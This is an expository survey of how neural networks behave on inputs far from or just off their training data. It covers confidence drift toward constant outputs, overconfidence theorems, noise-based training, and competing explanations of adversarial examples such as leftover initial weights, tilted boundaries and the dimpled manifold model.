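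They tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for Amazon reviews. The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how far a test set was from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The score was the average probability it assigned to test inputs being from the test set, which is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the predictions were to the optimal constant solution, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

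Some of the networks predicted both a value and its variance, and the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs. This fits a move towards the optimal constant solution, which has a high variance, and rules out a general shrinking of outputs towards zero. Results from a classifier with balanced classes would not distinguish the two explanations, because shrinking its outputs would also move its predictions towards the constant.

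The evidence has some weak points. The score measures how easily two datasets can be distinguished, which does not always match how hard the new one is for the model. Kang and colleagues give the example of a test set with only one type of training image, which would get a high score even though the model should do well on it. They also kept only misclassified reviews from the shifted Amazon data, to strengthen the shift. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this probably exaggerates the trend for that dataset.

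Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a constant bias b. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so Wφ is smaller while b stays the same. This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. If each of four layers passed on 70% of the usual signal, 24% would be left at the end. In a two-class network, a gap of 6 between the logits, or 99.8% confidence, would then fall to 1.44, or 81%.

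Their measurements on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit this account. In the later layers, Wφ shrank as they rotated digits further or added more noise to photographs. When they set the features in a late layer of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to zero, leaving only constants, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

The theory behind this mechanism covers a simpler case, deep ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. When these networks are very deep and wide, each weight matrix responds almost entirely to a single direction. If the features entering any one layer have little component along that layer's direction, the network's final output is small. For networks with one bias at the end, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples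 closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the optimal constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Whether drifting towards a constant output makes a system cautious depends on the loss function. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing. One network learned to predict the points for each action. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. The network's outputs drifted towards these values as the images became noisier, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier in the same task almost never abstained, because its outputs drifted towards how often each label was correct in training, and abstaining was never the correct label.

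### How both results can be true

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every logit by α. Suppose a photograph produces a logit lead of 7 between two classes, which gives 99.9% confidence. An unfamiliar image with the same norm produces features a tenth as large, so its lead is 0.7 and its confidence is 67%. Multiplying that image by 10 brings its lead back up to 7. The drift toward lower confidence comes from changing an input's direction, while the high-confidence theorem describes what happens when its norm increases.

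The theory of Kang and colleagues limits inputs to length 1, and the box of valid images limits their length in a similar way. A 32-by-32 colour image in uniform mid-grey has a length of 27.7, and a pure white one, the longest possible, has a length of 55.4. Images within the box can therefore vary widely in direction but cannot grow much longer. This is why the drift often dominates on real images, although the clipped noise images show that staying within the box does not guarantee low confidence.

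*Exactness at Inference* attributes the difference between the two results to the type of network and the number of input dimensions. According to the paper, a high-dimensional input far enough from the data moves the features into a region where the network outputs little more than its bias, which is close to the optimal constant solution. The direction of the input must also matter, because the high-confidence theorem shows that distance alone makes a ReLU classifier without normalisation layers more confident.

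Normalisation changes how networks behave far from the data. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the input by 10 makes little difference to later layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output over random initialisations grow without limit, but one such layer anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set.

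The proof depends on how gradient descent trains the network. Other parameter settings with equally low training loss can still produce arbitrarily large outputs. The bound is also loose, since it grows with the number of training examples. For a classifier, bounded logits would prevent confidence from approaching 1, but a logit difference of 7 between two classes already gives 99.9% confidence.

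Layer normalisation helped in practice. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it. On small proteins, it was about 0.6 for both. But the benefit depends on the target, because an output that levels off is wrong if the true function continues in a straight line. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (a related method) and with neither, so the drift does not require normalisation.

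### Tests on newer models

Later evidence for the shrinking-feature mechanism is mixed. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features, in which photographs of house numbers produced features clustered near zero. But in *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein found that smaller features on unfamiliar inputs are not a general rule in publicly available ImageNet models. In some models, unfamiliar images produced larger features than ordinary test images, although plain synthetic images, such as a single colour, often produced small ones. Müller and Hein note that the earlier evidence for the rule came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

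They also report how well confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar images in 44 ImageNet models. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images passed. On average, 58.9% of the images in NINCO, a collection cleaned to remove images of ImageNet classes, also passed. The figure ranged from 29.0% for the most accurate model to 79.0% for the least accurate. Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but in most of these models it falls too little to separate them well from familiar ones.

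In vision transformers, the mechanism cannot work in its simplest form. *GEODE* (2026) points out that these models apply layer normalisation just before the final classifier, which gives the features nearly the same length for every input. Any loss of confidence must come from the direction of the features. In models that predict properties of materials, *MOOD* (2026) found that the length of the internal features was no better than chance at identifying shifted inputs, possibly because the length follows the size of the predicted quantity.

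### Random noise and optimised noise

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. In the first, they used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples for an MNIST classifier. In every layer, the features of these examples were larger than those of ordinary digits, possibly because the attack aligns the input with the network's weights.

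The second case arose without any search, in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. When the photographs were blurred, the network's features shrank as usual. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made them grow instead, and the network predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an off-distribution input can produce a strong response whenever it contains a pattern the network relies on, whether the pattern is there by chance, as sometimes happens with random inputs, or because an optimiser searched for it.

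Hein and colleagues compared random and optimised noise. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then smoothed the images and restored their contrast. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on ordinary test images and 0.825 on the noise. The drop is in line with Kang and colleagues, but 0.825 is still far above the 0.1 of the optimal constant solution. They then used projected gradient descent to raise the network's confidence on each noise image, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The average rose to 1.000, although the images still looked like noise. The same search gave 1.000 for a network trained on MNIST, whose average on the original noise was 0.463.

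Low confidence on arbitrary inputs is therefore no evidence that a network will have low confidence on inputs found by a search. This remains true of newer architectures. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) searched for unrecognisable images that a vision transformer would assign to a chosen class, and the transformer's median confidence in that class was 99.6%.

Hein and colleagues also tried to train the overconfidence away. Their simpler method, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confidence on them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) adds a search. For each noise image z it minimises the penalty at the worst point nearby,

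max log confidence(u), over all u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

and it finds u approximately with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives the average confidence of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Neither method raised the error on ordinary test images, which was 8.87% for normal training and for CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

| Input | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
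| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA lowered confidence on noise to exactly the optimal constant value, but a search close to the same kind of noise still found images with a confidence of 0.985. Training on noise had constrained the network at typical noise images but not at the worst points around them. ACET constrained those points too, because it searched for them during training. Both methods lowered confidence on house numbers, but neither changed it much on photographs of other objects, which look more like the training data than like noise.

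ACET did not remove the effect of scaling either. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. For MNIST it rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is consistent with the theorem but so large that the effect doesn't matter in practice. After clipping to valid pixel values, the share of scaled noise images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN.

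The lower confidence on adversarial examples surprised Hein and colleagues, because ACET trains only on noise far from the data and adversarial examples are close to real images. Average confidence on adversarial examples fell to 0.369 for SVHN, but only to 0.854 for MNIST and 0.863 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure was still higher than that network's confidence on ordinary test images, 0.728. The attacks on the colour images could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the common limit of 8/255. A less confident prediction can still be wrong, so these figures do not show that ACET made the networks more accurate under attack.

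## Why small steps away from the data can change the output

A point can be very close to the training data and still lie outside its distribution. Missing data may therefore help explain adversarial examples, though the link is less obvious than for distant inputs because adversarial examples lie so close to real photographs. On the half circle from the first section, every training point is at distance 1 from the origin. Moving one of these points outward to distance 1.001 puts it only 0.001 from the curve, but the training distribution has no density there. The training examples fix the model's values along the curve, but not how fast those values change as the input moves away from it at right angles.

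How much a small step changes the output depends on that rate of change. Suppose every training input has the form (x₁, 0) and the correct output is x₁. The function x₁ + c·x₂ fits the training data perfectly for any c. A step of 0.01 in the second coordinate changes the output by 0.01c, which is negligible if c is 1 and large if c is 1,000. Explaining adversarial examples by missing data therefore requires explaining why training would leave a steep slope in off-manifold directions.

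### Weights that training never changes

In a linear model, c comes from the random initialization of the weights. The model computes a score w·x + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is the input multiplied by a number. Every update to w is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and so is the total change in w over training. We can split w into a part inside the subspace that the training inputs span and a part w⊥ at right angles to it. Gradient descent changes only the part inside, so w⊥ keeps its random initial values, as c does in the example above.

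The subspace spanned by the training inputs always passes through the origin. If the data lie on a flat sheet that misses the origin, say because the second coordinate is always 0.5, the inputs also span the direction from the origin to the sheet, so training changes the weight in that one direction too.

An attacker who steps a distance r along w⊥ changes the score by r‖w⊥‖. A random off-manifold step of the same length typically changes it by only r‖w⊥‖/√ℓ, where ℓ is the codimension. With about 2,900 off-manifold directions, the random step has less than a fiftieth of the effect. This partly explains why noise was much less harmful than perturbations found by search in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. All off-manifold directions lack data, but the score changes steeply only along those that line up with w⊥.

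### How tiny changes add up

The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues needs no manifold. If each input value may change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation of a linear model is ε·sign(w), and it changes the score by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights have average absolute value m, the change is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs n even though no single input changes by more than ε. For example, 3,072 random weights with variance 1/3,072, a common choice for initial values, have an L1 norm of about 44. With ε at 8/255, the score changes by about 1.39. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.03.

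Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression trained to classify handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Perturbing the images with an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was visible, but the digits were still readable. They argue that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. When they moved a digit along one adversarial direction, a network's logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which is hard to reconcile with the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

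Tanay and Griffin object that the score w·x also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score. They trained one linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, on 28 by 28 pixel images of 3s and 7s, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. At both sizes, the typical change per pixel had to be about 0.16 to make the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits.

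The objection holds when the weights resemble the images, because w·x and ε‖w‖₁ then grow together. The SVM's weight vector was of this kind, since it looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. The objection fails for random weights of variance 1/n, because the terms of w·x largely cancel and its size hardly depends on n, while ε‖w‖₁ grows as √n. The untrained part w⊥ is a more extreme case, because it adds nothing to the score of an input in the data subspace.

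*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves √n growth for common networks at initialisation. The 2018 paper also suggests that outside the training set, the gradients of trained networks tend to revert to what they were like at initialisation. If that is right, dimension matters to the extent that the initial randomness remains after training.

Other theorists explain adversarial examples by high-dimensional geometry alone. They show that in certain distributions, most points lie close to a class boundary or a misclassified region. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested such arguments on image datasets built to differ in input dimension. It found that key assumptions of these arguments did not hold, and concluded that geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples.

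### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. Moving a black-sided image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey. Moving it further turns that half white, so the image really does belong to the other class. The images are high-dimensional and the model is linear, so these two properties together can't be sufficient for adversarial examples.

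What has to be added, in their view, is a boundary that tilts towards the data. Let a be a direction that separates the classes well and z a direction in which the data hardly vary. A classifier with the weight vector

cos θ · a + sin θ · z

gives nearly the same answers for a wide range of angles θ, because z is nearly constant across the data. The distance from a typical image to the boundary, however, shrinks in proportion to cos θ. If the variance along z is a millionth of the variance along a, and the data follow a normal distribution, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the classifications and brings the boundary about six times closer. If the variance along z is zero, no classification changes at any angle short of 90 degrees.

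Overfitting can produce the tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, an SVM with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large weights) deviated from the ideal direction by 3% of a right angle. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every noise image correctly but deviated by 97% of a right angle. The unregularised SVM's adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, much like those of deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, weak regularisation also produced a large tilt and raised the test error.

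The SVM never tilted in directions where the digits did not vary at all, since there is nothing to overfit there. A model trained by gradient descent from random weights starts with a tilt in those directions, and training does not remove it. The boundary can therefore lie close to the data because of overfitting or because of this leftover tilt. The two explanations need different evidence, since overfitting should depend on the labels and the noise in the data, while the leftover tilt should depend on the initial weights.

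Regularisation also works only in suitable coordinates. Tanay and Griffin took the principal components of the digits (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary, ordered by variance), rescaled them to have equal variance, and trained a regularised SVM. Its test error was only 1.5%. But the rescaling had greatly magnified components in which only rounding error varied, so a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change the predicted class.

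*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to slow learning instead. If the classes overlap along the manifold, a classifier needs the low-variance directions to separate them, but gradient descent learns those directions slowly, so training stops with a poor margin. In linear regression, for example, a direction with a ten-thousandth of another's variance takes about ten thousand times as many steps to learn. If this explanation is right, longer training should help, which would not be expected if the cause were overfitting.

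### A proof for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, carried the frozen-weight argument over to a nonlinear network. It has d inputs and m hidden units and computes

N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m·max(0, w_m·x),

and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each w_i starts with independent normal entries of variance 1/d. Each u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, so training by gradient descent changes only the first layer. The data lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Melamed and colleagues assume nothing else about the examples, not even how many there are.

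The gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is again a multiple of the input, or a sum of such multiples, so the part of w_i at right angles to the data, written ŵ_i, never changes. At a data point x₀, the slope of N in the off-manifold directions is the sum of u_i·ŵ_i over the active units, meaning those whose output is not stuck at zero. Which units are active depends only on the trained parts of the weights, because x₀ has no off-manifold component. The sum therefore consists of k independent random vectors, where k is the number of active units. Its squared length is on average kℓ/(md), and random vectors in so many dimensions rarely fall far short of their average length. The theorem is that the slope is at least

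√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance. If those components are treated as the data subspace, ℓ is 2,856. With half the units active, the bound is 0.48 and the typical slope is about 0.68. The width of the network doesn't matter, only the share of its units that are active. Treating the data this way favours the theorem, because the other 5% of the variance lies in directions assumed to be empty, and training would change their weights somewhat.

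A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. If the slope stays at 0.68 along the way, a step of that length changes the output by about 1.2. This would flip a prediction with an output of 1 (73% confidence) but not one with an output of 5 (99.3%). Attacks of this size also succeed against confident predictions, so at this scale the initial weights of a two-layer network are too small to fully explain them. Training the output layer, which the theorem excludes, could make the slope steeper.

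A steep slope doesn't prove that the class flips, because units can switch on and off as the input moves. The second theorem deals with this by choosing the direction carefully. For an input with a positive output, the perturbation is

z = α · (sum of ŵ_i with u_i < 0 − sum of ŵ_i with u_i > 0),

with α a suitable step size, and for a negative output it points the opposite way. Take the positive case. For a unit with negative u_i, the product ŵ_i·z contains the term α‖ŵ_i‖², which is about αℓ/d. The terms that involve the other units are random in sign and add up to roughly α√(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, the first term wins. Every unit with negative u_i then receives a larger input, and no unit with positive u_i does. The active negative units alone push the output from N(x₀) down to −N(x₀) or lower. Up to its sign, the direction is the same for every input, so one universal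 direction works against all the data.

The theorem bounds the length of z by

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units whose u_i has the opposite sign to the prediction. When k′ is a fixed share of m and ℓ a fixed share of d, the bound is a constant times the output. Outputs at the points closest to the boundary grow very slowly with d, because training all but stops once they are large enough, while the length of an image grows as √d. In high enough dimensions the perturbation is therefore tiny compared with the image.

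The proof also requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d).

CIFAR-10 has 2,856 off-manifold directions. The right-hand side is about 2,730 for eight hidden units and 3,181 for nine, so the inequality holds for at most eight. Even with eight, if a quarter of the units are active and have the opposite sign, the guaranteed length is 47 times the output. An output of 1 would then allow a perturbation longer than the vector of pixel values for a uniformly mid-grey image. A network with 1,000 hidden units would need about 880,000 off-manifold directions.

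Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the constants are surely loose. The slope theorem holds at any width, but for networks of realistic width and images of this size, the results establish only the slope, not that an adversarial example exists.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover initial weights cause the slope, smaller initial weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m) when the initial weights have standard deviation β. Lowering β from 1/√d to 1/(d√2), which is about 78 times smaller for CIFAR-10 images, brings the slope below 1/√d, or 0.018. An output of 1 would then need a perturbation about as long as the largest possible image.

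L2 regularisation adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In plain gradient descent this is the same as weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size. The examples also update weights inside the data subspace, but weights outside it only shrink. After T steps, the weights outside are (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times their initial size, and the upper bound on the slope shrinks by the same factor.

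How much weight decay shrinks the leftover weights depends on the step size η, the decay λ and the number of steps. With η at 0.1 and λ at 0.0005, the leftover weights halve about every 14,000 steps. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes a digit classifier trained with a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001 for 12,000 steps (40 passes through the data in batches of 200). That is enough to shrink the leftover weights by only 1.2%, so a network trained with weight decay can still keep nearly all of its initial slope.

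Melamed and colleagues tested the prediction in networks where every layer was trained. One experiment used a three-layer network and digits projected onto 32 principal components, so that the data lay in a subspace. The smaller the first layer's initial weights were, the further an attacker had to move the digits to change the output, whether the perturbations were off-manifold or unrestricted. Attacks confined to the data subspace were about equally easy whatever the initial weights. Only those weights differed, so this is good evidence that their size causes the off-manifold weakness in such networks. It also shows that the weakness inside the subspace has some other cause.

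### Deeper networks and other optimisers

The first-layer weights in unused directions stay frozen even when the second layer is also trained. In a fully connected network of any depth, the gradient for the first layer is an error signal from the layers above multiplied by the input, so directions absent from the inputs are absent from the update. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) states as a lemma that first-layer weights in these directions stay fixed without weight decay and are multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step with it. Later layers can still amplify or suppress the signal that passes through the frozen weights, so the slope of the whole network is harder to bound.

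*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for deep networks without nonlinear units, with all layers trained. The networks reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has numbers, and the true signals lie in an unknown subspace. With weight decay, gradient descent first fits the data quickly, and then the response to measurements outside the subspace fades over a much longer second phase. Stopping training as soon as the loss levelled off would miss most of that second phase.

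The theory of Laus and colleagues also predicts that weight decay makes a network less sensitive to noise in the measurements. For signals of 200 numbers, 100 measurements and a five-dimensional subspace, the predicted error is around 2.2 times the noise level with weight decay and at least 11.5 times without it, ignoring constant factors. Experiments with a five-layer ReLU network and data from three subspaces showed the same benefit. However, they used Gaussian noise and did not include a search for the worst perturbation.

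Two features of practical image classifiers weaken the argument. The first is the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates are no longer weighted sums of the inputs and can leave the data subspace. Its variant AdamW includes weight decay, and *Subspace Networks* (2025) argues that the decay exponentially shrinks the parts of the weights outside the main gradient directions.

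Convolution is the more serious problem. A first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and is applied to patches from all over the image. Patches of real photographs vary at least a little in all 27 directions, so training affects every part of the filter. A milder version of the effect remains in convolutional networks, because patches vary little in some directions, and training changes the filter slowly in those directions or fits it to noise.

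### Curved manifolds

The manifold of natural images is presumably curved, in which case the proof does not apply even to fully connected networks. The vertical direction points off the half circle at its top but runs along the curve at either end, so examples at the ends train the vertical weights. Data on a low-dimensional curved surface can span the entire input space, leaving no weight unchanged by training. Melamed and colleagues pose the open question of which manifolds, data distributions and networks still guarantee a small off-manifold perturbation.

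*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) gives a partial result for data on a smooth curved manifold. In the limit of infinite data, a sufficiently large and fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so the loss has no slope along it. Any slope that a gradient-based attack uses must therefore point off the manifold. The result does not explain why that slope would be steep, and no real network has zero loss on every natural image.

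### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2018 that the number of off-manifold directions has a strong influence on adversarial examples. A short calculation makes the point plausible. Suppose a model is correct within a distance r of every training example, and consider a place on the manifold at distance r/10 from the nearest one. Around it, look at all the off-manifold displacements of length up to r. Those that stay within r of the training example make up a fraction

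(1 − 0.01)^(ℓ/2)

of the volume. With one off-manifold direction this is 99.5%. With 2,856 it is less than one in a million. In a space like that, being close to the manifold and even closer to a training example along it is no protection, because almost all of the volume nearby lies just beyond the region where the model is known to be correct.

Most of those displacements look like random noise and do no harm, so their volume does not measure the danger. The calculation shows how little the examples constrain the output, and the slope determines how large the errors are.

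### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose a shape for the decision boundary. Their small experiment placed red and blue training points on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. The learned boundary was a nearly horizontal surface that hugged the sheet, rather than the vertical wall between the colours that one would expect. Shallow dimples took it just below the red points and just above the blue ones, so moving a red point down by a tiny amount puts it on the blue side.

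On this account, the boundary first moves close to the manifold, usually quickly, and then forms the dimples. Shamir and colleagues think networks prefer such boundaries because a steep slope at right angles to the data lets the boundary separate the classes with shallow dimples instead of sharp turns. This also explains why a perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole looks like noise rather than guacamole. Real guacamole pictures are far away along the manifold, and the perturbation moves the image in a direction unrelated to them.

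Nobody can plot the boundary for photographs, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary while a 50-layer network trained. The distance dropped over the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. This is consistent with the boundary first clinging to the data and then dimpling, but the boundary was already close before training began, and a tilting boundary would also move closer. They also attacked images by moving them either along an estimated manifold or off it, and the off-manifold attacks needed much smaller changes. However, on two of three datasets, ordinary adversarial perturbations were less perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random vectors would be.

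The dimpled model is hard to reconcile with the frozen-weight theorem, although Melamed worked on both. In the model, training builds the steep slope because it is useful, whereas in the theorem the slope arises by chance from the initial weights and training fails to remove it. The cube experiment can't settle which explanation is right for images. Its sheet of data misses the origin, and its only off-manifold direction is the one from the origin to the sheet, so training does change the weights along that direction. With thousands of off-manifold directions, such an offset would let training change the weights along only one of them.

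Most published criticism addresses manifold explanations in general. For example, Salvatore and colleagues object that some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, though their own theory also implies that others lie off it.

### The puzzle of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transfer between networks, which leftover random weights cannot easily explain. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) extends the analysis of Melamed and colleagues to two networks that start from different random weights. It proves, in a simplified two-layer setting, that their off-manifold gradients at the same input are almost uncorrelated. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√ℓ, or 0.02 at CIFAR-10 size, so a step along one network's gradient would change the other network's output only about a fiftieth as much as its own. Transfer must therefore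 come from something the networks learn, or at least from what their architectures share.

The linear explanation accounts better than the dimpled manifold model for transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should be vulnerable to changes in the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler models. When a linear classifier and the deep network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the linear explanation accounts for a significant share of the transferred errors but not all of them. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for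 the dimpled manifold model, and hope that the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for every network, will help to explain it.

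## Whether adversarial examples really lie off the data

The theory of untrained directions explains how a network can develop steep slopes off the data manifold, but it does not establish that attackers exploit those slopes. To test this, researchers need data with a known manifold, and nobody knows the manifold of photographs. The most informative experiments therefore use artificial images, which a program generates from a list of numbers called latent variables. These numbers serve as coordinates on the manifold, so researchers can move along it and measure how far an altered image is from it.

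### Letters from a known generator

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduces such a dataset, FONTS, made from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. For a given letter and typeface, six latent variables determine the image.

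Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on these images and attacked them with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they then searched for the closest image that the program could have drawn of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original test image. The distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, and they concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. They got the same result on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

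*Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* also gives a theoretical reason to expect adversarial examples to lie off the data manifold, namely that the loss of a well-trained network has almost no slope along it.

### What a random step would do

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any perturbation would have given the same result. On average, a fraction k/n of a random step's squared length in n dimensions lies along a flat k-dimensional surface. For 784 pixels and a 10-dimensional surface, the part of the step along the surface is √(10/784), or about 11%, of its total length, so the step meets the surface at about 84 degrees.

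| Surface in 784 dimensions | Length of a random step along the surface | Distance from the surface after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dimensions (one letter in one typeface) | 9% | 99.6% |
| 10 dimensions | 11% | 99.4% |
| 50 dimensions (the EMNIST approximation) | 25% | 96.8% |

Both columns are percentages of the step's total length. Harmless random noise would also have left the manifold almost at right angles, and the original would still have been the closest letter. Distance from the manifold is also an insensitive measure, because a perturbation with three times as large a share of its length along a 10-dimensional manifold as random noise would still end up 94% of its length away from the manifold.

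Attacks favour off-manifold directions only if their perturbations run along the manifold less than random steps do. The evidence is mixed. The dimpled-manifold experiments found the opposite on two of three datasets. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) uses an image generator to define the manifold and measures how much of a classifier's loss gradient lies in the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at an image. It reports that the gradients often align poorly with the manifold, and notes that random vectors also have some component in the tangent space.

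*GeoDetect* (2026) compares adversarial images with clean ones inside CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. The embeddings of adversarial images extended further in directions that are rare for clean images. This is a difference in the model's internal representation, and an image could have an unusual embedding without being far from the manifold in pixel space.

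### Attacks that stay on the manifold

A better test is to restrict the attacker to perturbations along the data manifold and count the errors that remain. If the off-manifold directions don't matter, this attack should work about as well as an unrestricted one. The comparison doesn't depend on the angle of the usual perturbation.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran this test on drawings of curves. The network classifies each curve by whether it crosses itself. In the SineNet version of the data, a program adds up 300 random sine waves, described by 1,200 latent variables, and draws the resulting curve in a 60-by-60-pixel image. The program also checks the curve for crossings, so the true label is available after any change to the latent variables. Kindermans and Staats trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66,355,200 of these drawings,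 each used only once.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | On the pixels, L2 norm 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean | On the latent variables, most effective size | 94.8% |
| With added noise | On the pixels, L2 norm 0.15 | 92.84% |

The attack on the pixels, with a perturbation that is very hard to see, lowered accuracy by 86 percentage points, while the attack along the manifold lowered it by 4.

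The attack's weakness on the manifold does not seem to come only from having fewer directions to search. The program draws each curve from 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions out of 3,600. For a linear model, restricting the attacker to 200 random directions would cut the effect of a step to about a quarter. A step four times as long could make up for this, and Kindermans and Staats tried nine step sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest. Accuracy was lowest at the third smallest step size. Larger steps changed the true label more often, and some made the curve easier to classify.

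The errors also differed in which drawings they affected. Kindermans and Staats measured how hard a drawing is by estimating how far its latent variables have to move before the true label changes, with a shorter distance meaning a harder drawing. About 6% of ordinary drawings were within the smallest tested distance of a label change, compared with 53% of the drawings that the network misclassified without any attack. The attack on the pixels worked on easy and hard drawings alike, including curves with large, obvious loops.

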